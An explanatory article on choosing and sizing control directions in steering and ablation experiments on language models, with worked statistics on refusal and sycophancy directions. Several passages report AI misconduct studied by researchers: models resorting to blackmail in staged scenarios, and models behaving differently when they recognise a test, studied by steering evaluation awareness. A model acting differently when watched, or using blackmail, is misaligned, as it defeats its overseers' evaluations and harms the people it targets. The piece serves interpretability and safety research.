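# Random-direction and sham controls in interpretability experiments: how many are needed, and how selection distorts the result

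## What the experiment tests and what can imitate an effect

Random-direction and sham controls are comparison runs in experiments that alter a language model's internal state and record how its output changes. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how these models work inside, look for a pattern in the model's internal numbers that goes with some behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request, then strengthen or remove that pattern while the model runs. If refusals become rarer, they usually conclude that the pattern plays a part in refusing. Controls are needed because refusals can also become rarer for reasons unrelated to the pattern. A random-direction control alters the model in the same way but uses a randomly generated pattern. A sham control runs the whole procedure without altering the model.

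### Directions and the two ways of intervening

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the activation, and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds to those numbers. The models in *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) have 28 or 32 layers and keep 3,584 or 4,096 numbers per token. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a score for every possible next token. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can read the activation at a given layer, change it, and let the remaining layers continue from there.

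An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is an arrow of length one in that space. If h is the activation and v is the direction, the product h·v, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, measures how far h extends along v. This is called the component of h along v.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, so h becomes h + cv, where c sets the strength and a negative c pushes the opposite way. Directional ablation sets the component along v to exactly zero and leaves the rest of h unchanged, so h becomes h − (h·v)v. Steering tests whether a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour, according to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), while ablation gives evidence on whether the direction is necessary for it.

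Researchers usually get a direction by subtracting activations. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one activation from the other, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations in later runs. A similar vector for weddings, added at the best layer, raised the share of GPT-2-XL completions that mentioned weddings from roughly 2% to over 90%. The difference between two prompts also includes features specific to those prompts, so later work averages over many examples.

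The refusal direction is such an average. It is the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean activation on harmless ones, scaled to length one. Earlier work traced refusal to a single direction of this sort. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) start from that work in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, using 32 prompts of each kind and reading the activations at one fixed token position.

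Suppose, in two dimensions, that the harmful mean is (5, 6) and the harmless mean is (2, 2). Their difference, (3, 4), has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (5, 10) has a component of 3 + 8 = 11 along v. Ablation subtracts 11v, leaving (−1.6, 1.2). Steering with c = 5 adds 5v, giving (8, 14).

The subtraction picks up whatever differs on average between the two sets of prompts, which may include their topic, tone or length, and nothing in it singles out refusal. The name "refusal direction" therefore describes how researchers built the vector, and they still have to test what the vector does inside the model.

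### Turning behaviour into a number

An experiment also needs an outcome score. For refusal, the obvious score is the share of prompts that the model refuses, but this requires a rule for what counts as a refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, search each answer for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". Joad and colleagues use WildGuard, a model trained to classify answers as refusals or compliance. If an intervention turns the answers into gibberish, the stock phrases disappear too, so the refusal rate measured by phrase search falls even though the model has not complied with the requests.

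Scoring by logit difference does not require reading the model's answer. Logits are the raw scores that the model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. Raj offers the model two answers, one that matches the behaviour and one that opposes it, with logits z₊ and z₋. The score is e^(z₊) / (e^(z₊) + e^(z₋)), which is the probability of the matching answer when only those two are allowed. If the matching answer's lead falls from 3 to 1, the score falls from 0.95 to 0.73, even though the model would still pick that answer. However, Raj also finds that effects on this score do not necessarily carry over cleanly to free-form text, which is closer to ordinary use.

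Many researchers use another model to rate free text. Turner and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge whether completions were about a target topic. These judges need to be checked against human raters. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared an automatic judge with three human raters. The judge failed their calibration test, so they treated its scores across the control directions as descriptive only.

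Whatever the score, the effect is a subtraction: the score with the intervention minus the score without it.

### Rival explanations for a change

Luo and colleagues point out that a change in behaviour is not enough to establish its cause. The possible causes they list are the intended concept, a direction that disrupts the model broadly, an artefact of how the direction was built, and a general tendency to oppose the user. In a refusal experiment, four rival explanations matter most.

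**Randomness in generation and scoring.** A model usually picks its next token partly at random, and the temperature setting controls how much. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models, five times at each of four temperatures, and used a judge to label every answer as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. At temperature 1, between 13% and 24% of the prompts, depending on the model, received at least two different labels across the five runs. At temperature 0, 5% to 12% still did, even though the model always takes the top-scoring token and chance should play no part.

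Some of that residue comes from the hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes differences between supposedly identical runs to limited numerical precision. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a fixed prompt at temperature zero produced different text from the 58th token on when it was run in a batch of eight copies instead of alone. Three larger batches matched the solo run, so the test shows that batching can change the output, but not how often it does.

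The judge also adds noise. Larsen's two judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers that both labelled, and for one model the share of prompts with a flip across all settings was 32% under one judge and 27.3% under the other. Flips go both ways, so they partly cancel in an average over many prompts. They can look like an effect in a small set of prompts, or in one that researchers chose for its behaviour.

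Steering of a given strength may disrupt the model regardless of direction. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and by 7.8 at double that strength, both clearly different from no steering. The directions under study had much larger effects, moving the outcome by 18 to 34 points relative to the random direction.

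*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas a model can adopt, tests 50 random directions at each of three layers. At the three layers, 36, 30 and 20 of the 50 passed the filter the study applies to its meaningful features, but none reproduced the specific effect of bringing out the assistant persona.

In other experiments, random directions have little effect. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models declining to answer, one generation run showed no clear trend as the strength of the random directions increased. The size of the effect therefore depends on the model, the strength and the score, so each experiment needs its own measurement.

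**A broader property.** The candidate direction, the one the experiment makes a claim about, may produce its effect through a property it shares with many other directions. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to requests too incomplete to answer. Most pairs were only moderately aligned and several were close to perpendicular, yet steering along any of the directions had nearly the same effect. In Gemma 2 9B, refusals rose from 50% to 92–100% on prompts that call for refusal, and from 50% to 93–100% on benign ones. An experimenter who had tested only the hate-speech direction would have seen a large effect and might have attributed it to hate speech.

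Zhao and colleagues used a second measurement to separate two such properties. They built one direction from activations at the end of the user's instruction, which tracks harmfulness, and another from activations at the end of the full prompt, which tracks refusal. Both directions make a model refuse harmless instructions, so the refusal rate alone can't distinguish them. The researchers then appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The model tended to answer yes under the harmfulness direction but no under the refusal direction.

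Models may also differ in what makes them refuse. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), refusal depended on harm in two of the four models and on moral content more broadly in a third. The result for the fourth was unclear.

**Selection.** Researchers often test on prompts that the untouched model refused, because a prompt it already answers has no refusal to remove. Some of those prompts are borderline, and the model refused them by chance. On a second run it will answer a few of them, even without an intervention. Joad and colleagues sort their test prompts by the untouched model's behaviour, which fixes its score at 50%. They say in a footnote that part of the suppression they see under ablation is expected because of this sorting.

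The same problem arises with directions. Raj scans every layer, then tries nine strengths (including zero) at each of nine layers, and keeps the best layer. Some of that layer's score comes from luck on the data used for the search, so Raj freezes the choice and measures it again on fresh data.

### Why the untouched model is not enough

Researchers usually compare the altered model with the untouched one. A difference shows that something changed, but not why, because the two runs differ in several ways: the software generated the answers afresh, the intervention disturbed the activations, and the disturbance pointed along v. If the baseline comes from the run used to pick the prompts, selection also affects the difference. The comparison measures only the combined effect. Adding prompts makes that measurement more precise but doesn't separate the causes, so an experiment on 10,000 prompts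 can measure to within a fraction of a point an effect that any random push would have had.

To separate the effect of the property in question from the effect of the procedure, researchers take control directions, which lack the claimed content, and put them through the same procedure as the candidate. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that if the procedure is repeated exactly, any effect the controls produce must come from the procedure. Each control direction yields one measured effect, and together these effects form the null distribution, which describes the results to expect if the candidate were just another control.

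The p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the candidate's under that assumption. Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, and their candidate direction shifted the logit difference by 4.23 on average. Of 320 random directions, 95% shifted it by less than 2.35 and none reached 4.23, so the p-value is small.

A small p-value is evidence only against the null distribution used to calculate it. Random directions test whether any disturbance would produce the effect. Beating them doesn't rule out that the effect comes from a broader property of the tested direction, because random directions would lack that property. The p-value also doesn't account for how many things the researchers tried. When the null hypothesis is true, about one test in twenty still gives a p-value below 0.05. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*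 (2025) reports that a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing, produced "significant" correlations with the sentiment of film reviews once the analysis had tried enough combinations of layer and component. The title refers to a brain scan in which a dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs of people, also because so many comparisons were made.

A null distribution may not centre on zero. It does in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) because the paper measures the alignment between two vectors, and every random direction has an equally likely opposite whose alignment cancels it out. Changes in refusal rate may not cancel in this way. If steering along a direction and steering against it both garble the answer, both lower the refusal rate, and the average over random directions falls below the unmodified model's rate.

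### An invented experiment

The following experiment is invented, and its numbers stay the same throughout. In a screening run, a researcher gives a model 1,000 requests, once each. She keeps 100 requests that the model refused, so their refusal rate in that run is 100% by construction.

She then steers the model against a candidate refusal direction, and it refuses 62 of the 100 requests. She also runs the same requests again with no intervention, and once for each of a set of random directions.

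| Run on the 100 chosen requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Screening run, no intervention | 100% |
| Fresh run, no intervention | 82% |
| Random directions | 78% on average, standard deviation 5 points |
| Candidate direction | 62% |

The standard deviation describes how much the refusal rate varies from one random direction to another. If these rates follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the random directions leave the refusal rate between 73% and 83%.

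The model refused 38 points less often with the candidate direction than in the screening run, and a paper could report that figure accurately. But the model also refused less in the fresh run, without any change to its activations, and less still under directions with no meaning. The candidate may therefore account for only part of the 38-point drop.

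## Choosing what the control directions are

In the invented experiment, the model refused 78% of the requests on average under random directions and 62% under the candidate. How much this 16-point gap establishes depends on which properties the random directions share with the candidate. If the candidate has a larger effect than a control, the difference must come from something the control lacks. A control that shares more of the candidate's properties therefore rules out more rival explanations, but the candidate is also less likely to have a larger effect than that control.

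| Control | How researchers make it | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random direction | Draw random numbers | Any push of this strength changes the behaviour |
| Random direction within the main components | Mix the axes along which activations vary most | Any push along those axes changes the behaviour |
| Label-shuffled direction | Rebuild the candidate from its own data with the labels randomised | Any vector built from this data in this way changes the behaviour |
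| Reversed candidate | Multiply the candidate by −1 | Any disturbance along this axis changes the behaviour, whichever way it points |
| Unrelated-concept direction | Apply the candidate's method to texts about something else | Any meaningful contrast changes the behaviour |
| Matched feature | Pick other learned features that are active as often and as strongly | Changing this much of the model's activity changes the behaviour |

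### Isotropic random directions

An isotropic random direction is equally likely to point any way. To make one, a researcher draws an independent number from a standard normal distribution for each dimension of the activation, then divides the resulting vector by its norm. Drawing the numbers uniformly between −1 and 1 would make directions toward the corners of a cube more likely than others.

In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost always close to perpendicular to the candidate. We can measure this with the cosine, which is the sum of the products of the matching entries of two vectors of length 1. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. If we rotate the axes so that the candidate lies along the first one, the cosine is the random direction's first entry. The squares of the random direction's d entries add up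 to 1, and all the entries have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. Since positive and negative values are equally likely, the cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d.

In d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the candidate has a standard deviation of 1/√d. In three dimensions that is 0.58, so random directions often point roughly along the candidate. In 100 dimensions it is 0.1. Qwen3-14B, which Luo and colleagues steered against sycophancy, represents each token with 5,120 numbers, so the standard deviation should be 0.014. The cosines of their 320 isotropic directions had a standard deviation of 0.0141. A cosine of 0.1 would be about seven standard deviations from the average, which happens in fewer than one draw in a trillion. Drawing more directions makes the null distribution smoother but doesn't add any that resemble the candidate.

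We therefore can't infer from the 16-point gap in the invented experiment whether a direction for a topic such as chemistry would work as well as the refusal direction, because no isotropic draw would come near a chemistry direction either.

A second weakness of isotropic directions is that vectors of equal length can evidently disrupt a model to very different degrees. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* describes a staged scenario in which a model can resort to blackmail. At twice the strength used in the paper's main experiment, a direction for calm eliminated blackmail and left most answers coherent, while random directions of the same strength destroyed the output. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem with KL matching, which sets each direction's strength so that all of them change the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount.

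### Controls made from the model's own activations

Activations vary more along some directions than others. Principal component analysis finds the axis along which a set of activations varies most, then the perpendicular axis with the most remaining variation, and so on. Luo and colleagues kept the top eight axes and drew random directions from the eight-dimensional space they span. If these directions had the same effect as the candidate direction, it would probably be because the later layers respond to almost any change within that space.

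Using fewer dimensions also makes the cosines between the candidate and the controls larger. If the candidate lay wholly inside the eight-dimensional space, the standard deviation of its cosine with these controls would be 1/√8, or .354. The measured value was .338, which implies that the candidate's projection onto the space has about 95% of the candidate's length (.338/.354). This family therefore tests the candidate against directions from a space that contains most of its length, and the number of axes the researchers keep determines how large that space is.

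Label-shuffled directions resemble the candidate even more closely. The sycophancy candidate comes from pairs of texts, one showing the wanted behaviour and the other the unwanted one. Luo and colleagues subtracted the two activations in each pair and averaged the differences. To make a control, they reversed each difference with probability one half and averaged again. The control uses the same texts, layer and arithmetic as the candidate, but its differences no longer run consistently from sycophantic to non-sycophantic. It is meant to catch artefacts of construction, such as an odd format shared by the texts that might leave a trace in any vector built from them.

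### The three families compared

Luo and colleagues made 320 control directions of each of the three kinds and ran all 960 on the same 128 prompts at layer 28. Before seeing the results, they fixed the tests and set the threshold at p < .01, which required about 300 controls of each kind. They checked whether the controls exceeded the candidate's average effect on the logit difference, which was 4.23.

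| Control family | Standard deviation of cosine with candidate | Controls with a cosine of at least .5 | Effect that 95% of controls stayed below | Controls that beat the candidate | Holm p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | .014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | .00935 |
| Main components | .338 | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | .00935 |
| Label-shuffled | .577 | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | .01558 |

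Each p-value is the number of controls that did at least as well as the candidate, plus one, divided by the total number of controls plus one. No isotropic direction did as well as the candidate, so that family's p-value is 1/321, or .0031. To correct for the three comparisons, Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by three, the next by two and the largest by one, then raises any result that is lower than the one before it to match. The two families in which no control did as well as the candidate both have an adjusted p-value of .00935. In the label-shuffled family, four controls did at least as well, so the p-value is 5/321, or .01558, which is above the threshold.

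The plan also required a second test, on the prompts where steering worked worst. An average can hide prompts that move the wrong way, so Luo and colleagues took the seventh-smallest of the 128 effects, roughly the bottom 5%, and compared it with the same figure for each control. For the candidate it was −1.5, meaning that steering made at least seven prompts worse by 1.5 or more. The candidate failed against all three families of controls, with adjusted p-values of .969, .872 and .794. It had to pass both tests against every family, so the overall verdict was negative. Luo and colleagues don't know how large an improvement the second test could have detected, so they treat that failure as a lack of evidence and don't conclude that the effect is absent.

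On average, main-component and label-shuffled directions had far larger effects than isotropic ones at the same KL budget, but they were also more closely aligned with the candidate. The averages leave open whether that alignment explains the larger effects. After the planned analysis, the researchers pooled all 960 directions and sorted them by their cosine with the candidate.

| Average cosine with the candidate | Effect, as a share of the candidate's |
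|---|---|
| −.88 | −80% |
| −.49 | −17% |
| −.12 | +26% |
| .00 | +29% |
| +.12 | +54% |
| +.30 | +73% |
| +.49 | +85% |
| +.69 | +91% |
| +.90 | +97% |
| +1.00 (the candidate) | 100% |

A direction perpendicular to the candidate had more than a quarter of the candidate's effect, a share that general disturbance might account for. The effect rose steeply with the cosine between the direction and the candidate, reaching 73% of the candidate's effect at a cosine of .30, where only 9% of a direction's squared length lies along the candidate. It grew by only another 27 percentage points as the cosine rose from .30 to 1.

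Beating isotropic directions is therefore weak evidence that the researchers have found the right direction. Many directions at a cosine of .30 with the candidate would also have beaten 95% of the isotropic controls, and someone who found one of them first could have published it as the sycophancy direction. The results support the claim that some direction roughly aligned with the candidate affects sycophancy, but they don't show that it is the candidate itself.

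The pooled table has a weakness, because the directions with high cosines come from different families than those near zero and may differ from them in other ways. However, cosine and effect were also correlated within families, with a rank correlation of .94 among the label-shuffled directions and .84 among the main-component ones. The correlation was only .16 among the isotropic directions, because their cosines hardly varied. In a separate check, the researchers built directions with a known alignment to the gradient, which is the direction that raises the score fastest. Increasing the alignment tenfold, from .02 to .20, raised the effect only 2.5-fold, from 1.70 to 4.27. These figures all come from one behaviour at one layer of one model, and nobody yet knows whether the curve has the same shape elsewhere.

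### Why shuffled directions stay close to the candidate

A direction computed from randomly shuffled labels can lie close to the candidate or to its exact opposite, and using more pairs doesn't prevent this. The candidate's component does cancel out when averaged over many shuffles.

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the differences for n pairs. The candidate v is their average scaled to length one, and pᵢ = xᵢ·v is the component of xᵢ along v. A shuffled vector is w = (1/n)(ε₁x₁ + … + εₙxₙ), where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

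The component of w along v is (1/n)(ε₁p₁ + … + εₙpₙ), which averages to zero. The square of the sum contains a term pᵢ² for each pair, plus cross terms such as ε₁ε₂p₁p₂. The cross terms average to zero because the signs are independent, leaving only the squares. The typical size of the component is therefore the root mean square of the pᵢ, divided by √n.

The same argument applies to the length of w, which is typically the root mean square of the lengths |xᵢ|, again divided by √n. The cosine is the component divided by the length, so the two factors of √n cancel. What remains is the quantity that Luo and colleagues call A:

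standard deviation of the cosine ≈ A = rms(pᵢ) / rms(|xᵢ|)

Shuffling shrinks the average, and more pairs shrink it further. But it shrinks the component along the candidate direction and all the other components alike, and the experimenter then scales the vector back up to a working strength.

Two pairs in two dimensions are enough to check the formula. If their differences are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the candidate is the average, (1, 0). Each difference has a length of √2 and a component of 1 along the candidate, so A is 1/√2, or .71. The four ways of choosing the signs give (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosines with the candidate are 1, −1, 0 and 0. The standard deviation of these cosines is also .71. A would be the same with 200 pairs, half of each kind.

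If every pair yielded exactly the same difference, A would be 1, and every shuffled direction would be the candidate or its reverse. Researchers prefer pairs that agree with one another because they give a cleaner candidate, but shuffling these pairs removes the least of the candidate direction.

In the Qwen3-14B experiment, A was .606, close to the measured .577. To see how often shuffled directions stay aligned, Luo and colleagues calculated A for 21 combinations of data and layer, seven of them from the sycophancy pairs in Qwen3-14B, and drew 4,000 shuffled directions for each. The standard deviations of the cosines ranged from .44 to .92, and between 15% and 48% of the shuffled directions had a cosine of at least .5. The correlation between A and the simulated values was .979, and the average error was .075. All 21 cases come from three data sets and two related series of Qwen models,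 so other models may behave differently. Calculating A from stored activations takes one line of code and doesn't require running the model again. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing it with the distribution of cosines.

Researchers usually derive refusal directions from two unpaired groups of prompts, so they shuffle by randomly reassigning the prompts to two new groups. The same derivation works if each activation's deviation from the overall mean replaces the pair difference. A is then the spread of the activations along the candidate direction divided by their total spread.

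### Invalid tests and tests that discriminate little

Luo and colleagues correctly reject the inference that high cosines make the label-shuffled comparison invalid. A test is invalid if its false-positive rate exceeds its threshold. Sign-shuffling is valid when exchangeability holds, meaning that if the labels had no bearing on the outcome, every pair could just as well have been recorded the other way round. The candidate is then just another draw from the shuffled family, with a 1% chance of landing in the top 1%, whatever the cosines are.

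High cosines between the controls and the candidate make a real effect harder to detect. If the candidate works because of what it represents, a control that is nearly a copy of it will work nearly as well, and some of these controls will beat it by luck. The candidate failed in this way, since the four shuffled directions that did better had cosines of .93, .87, .86 and .80 with it. Their success is what one would expect if the candidate's direction matters, so a p-value of .01558 is poor evidence that it doesn't. Conversely, beating the shuffled controls is a hard test for a candidate to pass.

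Exchangeability is harder to establish. In the sycophancy pairs, the wanted answer always began with "No" and the unwanted one with "Yes", so the researchers had no reversed pairs to check whether this mattered. On a later data set, 19 of their 30 checks found systematic differences between groups of activations. Dropping the shuffled directions with the most uneven signs didn't change any decisions, which is reassuring about those decisions but doesn't prove exchangeability.

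The fixed order also allows an explanation that shuffling cannot exclude. When the coin reverses a pair, it swaps "No" and "Yes" along with the two behaviours. Shuffling removes whatever goes with the label in the data, including things researchers never meant to study, so a candidate that merely makes the model say "No" could beat its shuffled controls.

In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked models whether a statement followed from a premise or contradicted it. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" every time, missing all 4,957 contradictions in one test set. To correct this, they subtracted the mean activation on failures from the mean activation on successes and added the result at a late layer. When they applied it only to contradiction problems, the model got all of them right.

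Yuan and Vlachos then applied the same vector to problems the model had already been solving. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model now called valid inferences contradictions. Whenever the model had succeeded on a contradiction, it had also output the word "contradiction", so the vector had captured the word. Raising that word's output score directly had the same effect on three other reasoning benchmarks. They also report that vectors from their shuffle control still lay along the direction of the answer label. The controls supported the diagnosis, but the clearest evidence came from testing the vector on problems where better reasoning and a preference for one answer would produce different results.

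### New data and effects known in advance

Luo and colleagues used the same idea to test whether their steering corrected sycophancy or made the model contrary. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. Less sycophancy should help in the first case and do no harm in the second. They reapplied the directions in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored each model in two ways. All four combinations improved when the user was wrong, so a paper that reported only that result would have counted four successes. In three of the four, the score also fell when the user was right, which fits a general tendency to oppose the user. Only Qwen3-14B, on one of the two scores, maintained its performance when the user was right, and even there the share of correct answers to mistaken users fell from 79.7% to 78.1%.

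The choice of score affected the conclusion at least as much as the choice of control did. Three people also rated the models' free-text answers on these facts, and the models' ranking reversed. Steering made DeepSeek-V2-Lite state the correct fact to mistaken users 17 percentage points more often, without a clear loss when the user was right. For Qwen3-14B, the gain was under 2 points and indistinguishable from zero.

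The effect also generalized poorly. On 1,024 new test items from a collection of factual claims, the vector moved Qwen3-14B's logit difference by 0.37 in the intended direction, and reversing the vector moved it by 0.90 in the opposite direction. The effect did not replicate in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and in Gemma-3-27B the logit difference moved 0.13 in the wrong direction. Accuracy did not improve reliably in any of the three models, and none passed every comparison with the controls.

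Because so many directions had failed, the researchers checked whether any could pass by running positive controls, which are cases where a real effect is expected. The clearest case was a direction for continuing English text in French. They used 512 prompts and 999 controls per family, and changed the label-shuffled family so that exactly half the signs in every block of 16 pairs were reversed. The French direction passed every test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, including the test on the worst prompts. A direction for making text less toxic, which the researchers expected to be weaker, passed in DeepSeek-V2-Lite but failed in Qwen3-14B. All three passes depended on the exchangeability assumption, and none held up when the researchers allowed for a modest departure from it.

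### Reversing the candidate

The easiest control is to steer against the candidate direction v, which requires no new data. If an effect comes from general disturbance, steering along v and against it should change the score in roughly the same way, whereas the changes should be opposite if the effect comes from the direction of v. In the sycophancy experiment, steering along the candidate moved the score by +4.23 and steering along its exact reverse moved it by −3.90. The part of the effect that depends on the sign is half the difference between these changes, or 4.07, compared with 0.17 (half their sum) for the part that does not.

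*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* gives a less symmetrical example. The model resorted to blackmail in 67% of runs when unsteered, 13% when steered towards calm, and 80% when steered towards desperation. Because the rate could fall by 67 points but rise by only 33, unequal changes don't by themselves suggest a general disturbance. The invented experiment has even less room for an increase, since the model refuses 82% of the requests in a fresh run and steering towards refusal could add at most 18 points.

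Researchers who use directional ablation need control directions other than the reversed one, because ablating −v is the same operation as ablating v. Ablation subtracts (h·v)v from the activation h, and replacing v with −v changes the sign twice, which leaves the subtracted term unchanged.

Reversal also does not show what the direction represents. A vector that moves behaviour one way when added and the other way when subtracted must be systematically connected to that behaviour, but the connection may be accidental.

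### Directions from unrelated concepts

An accident of this kind occurred in a study of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers worry that a model might behave well in tests only because it recognizes them. One response is to suppress that recognition by steering and see whether the model behaves worse. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* tried this on a model trained to behave differently when it detected a test, and steering made the model act as if it were in ordinary use.

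Anthropic applied the method in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. It built vectors from pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and the other not, and subtracted them at every layer. As a baseline, it used several "random vectors". It built these from pairs of similarly structured sentences unrelated to safety, such as one in which a train arrives at a station and one in which it leaves, rather than sampling them from an isotropic distribution.

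Directions for unrelated concepts are a more demanding control than random directions, because they come from the same procedure as the candidate and represent something the model distinguishes in ordinary text. If they have the same effect as the candidate, the effect doesn't depend on the concept the researchers had in mind.

In Anthropic's card, one evaluation-awareness vector, made by contrasting an AI "undergoing testing" with an AI having a conversation, moderately increased misaligned behaviour during automated audits, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. Anthropic reports that the other awareness vectors and the random controls "had substantially smaller effects on both dimensions", meaning misaligned behaviour and how often the model said it was in a test.

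The UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency Team repeated the approach in 2026 on GLM-5, an open-weight model, using a scenario in which the model can resort to blackmail. One of the team's unrelated pairs contrasted a sentence about placing a book on the top shelf with one about placing it on the bottom shelf. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that the shelf vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as one of the evaluation-awareness vectors did. The model typically resorted to blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf, but never did when steered towards the top shelf, and in that case it often stated that it was being tested.

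The article is an AI-generated summary of the team's own post and gives no rates, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the account is right, the shelf vector would easily pass a reversal test. A sentence about shelves would also have an effect comparable to suppressing evaluation awareness, so a rise in blackmail after that suppression couldn't by itself show that the model had been behaving well because it recognised the test. Smith also reports that stronger steering sometimes had a weaker or opposite effect, and that the team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real adaptation to tests.

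The two results conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic found the smaller control effects in its automated audits. It also tested Claude Opus 4.6 in three scenarios, on blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, and the rate of misbehaviour stayed near zero under every vector. A control has no visible effect on a behaviour that hardly ever occurs. GLM-5 did resort to blackmail, so its rate could rise or fall. The experiments differ in model, test and starting rate, and we can't tell from them which difference matters.

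The GLM-5 result undermines reliance on a few unrelated pairs. Most pairs might do nothing while an occasional one has a large effect, and someone who tries three could easily miss it. A single pair with a large effect is equally poor evidence that large effects are common. Researchers who want a null distribution from this kind of control need many pairs, chosen before anyone has seen their effects. It would also help to report their cosines with the candidate, since it would be less surprising for a shelf vector to rival the evaluation-awareness vector if the two were partly aligned than if they were perpendicular.

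How unrelated the control concepts should be depends on the claim. Directions for trains and bookshelves are reasonable controls for the claim that a direction concerns refusal. They are too remote for the narrower claim that it concerns the refusal of hate speech, because any refusal direction would outperform them. That claim needs controls from other kinds of refusal, such as the ten other directions that Joad and colleagues computed, which had nearly the same effect.

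### Features matched for frequency and size

Some researchers intervene on features learned by a sparse autoencoder instead of on a difference between prompts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large, fixed set. These directions are called latents or features, and they often correspond to recognisable topics. Setting a latent to zero removes its contribution to the activation, so the natural control is to set other latents to zero.

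In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B everyday questions while steering it towards an irrelevant topic, such as body positions during a question about probability. In 7.4% of the answers, the model broke off with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and started again. It never did so in 7,892 runs without steering. The researchers identified 26 latents involved by comparing the model's activity on answers paired with their own questions and on answers paired with the wrong ones. Setting these latents to zero reduced the share of answers that started again by a quarter, to 5.5%, across nearly 4,900 answers in each condition. The quality of the first attempt hardly changed, so the intervention had not simply damaged the model. Setting randomly chosen latents to zero produced no reduction.

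The strength of that last comparison depends on how active the random latents were. Most latents in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given token, and setting an inactive latent to zero changes nothing. Suppose a candidate latent is active on one token in five and a control on one in a thousand. Removing the candidate then alters the model 200 times as often, and could have more effect even if neither latent had anything to do with self-correction. A control latent should therefore be active about as often as the candidate, and about as strongly when it is active. If both match, a difference in effect is more plausibly due to what the latents represent.

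Controls have to be matched on the text where the intervention takes place. McKenzie and colleagues found that their 26 latents were 4.4 times as active during off-topic passages as in ordinary episodes. A control matched on general text would be less active than the candidates in the passages where the model corrects itself, and would make the candidates look more specific than they are.

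## Giving the controls the same strength

A control that disturbs the model less than the candidate will usually have a smaller effect, whatever the two directions represent. In the invented experiment, the random directions lowered the refusal rate by 4 points from the fresh run, and the candidate lowered it by 20. If the random directions had also disturbed the model less, we could learn little from the two figures about what the candidate represents. Researchers therefore try to equalise strength first, by matching the length of the added vector, the size of the change to the activations, or the size of the change to the model's outputs on unrelated prompts.

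### Equal length and equal relative size

Every direction v has length one, so steering adds a vector cv of length |c|, and using the same c for the candidate and the control makes their added vectors equally long. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* matched its random directions this way, found that they had no clear effect, and concluded that the candidate works because of its orientation, not the size of the perturbation. That conclusion is correct if size means length, but vectors of equal length may disturb the model unequally, because later layers may respond strongly to one direction and hardly at all to another.

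A random direction can do less or more damage than the meaningful direction it is compared with. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, argues that it does less damage at the same length, which makes the meaningful direction look more distinctive than it is. In the blackmail experiments, the random directions did more damage. A control that garbles the answers can lower a refusal rate as much as the candidate does, which can hide a real effect.

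Activations also differ in length between layers, so adding a vector of the same length can be a larger relative change at one layer than at another. Raj therefore divides the length of the added vector by the average length of the activations at that layer. A vector of length 5 is 10% as long as an activation of length 50, but only 2.5% as long as one of length 200. Within a single layer, this ratio is no better than plain length for comparing a candidate with a control, because both are divided by the same number.

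The same ratio can have different effects at different layers. At seven depths in four models, Raj held the ratio at 0.20, steered along one behaviour's direction and measured the other behaviours. The average shift was about 0.036 at one depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six.

### Why random ablation does almost nothing

Directional ablation subtracts (h·v)v from the activation h, where v is a unit vector. The subtracted vector has length |h·v|, so the strength of the intervention depends on how much of the activation lies along v. Giving a control direction the same length as v therefore does not give it the same strength.

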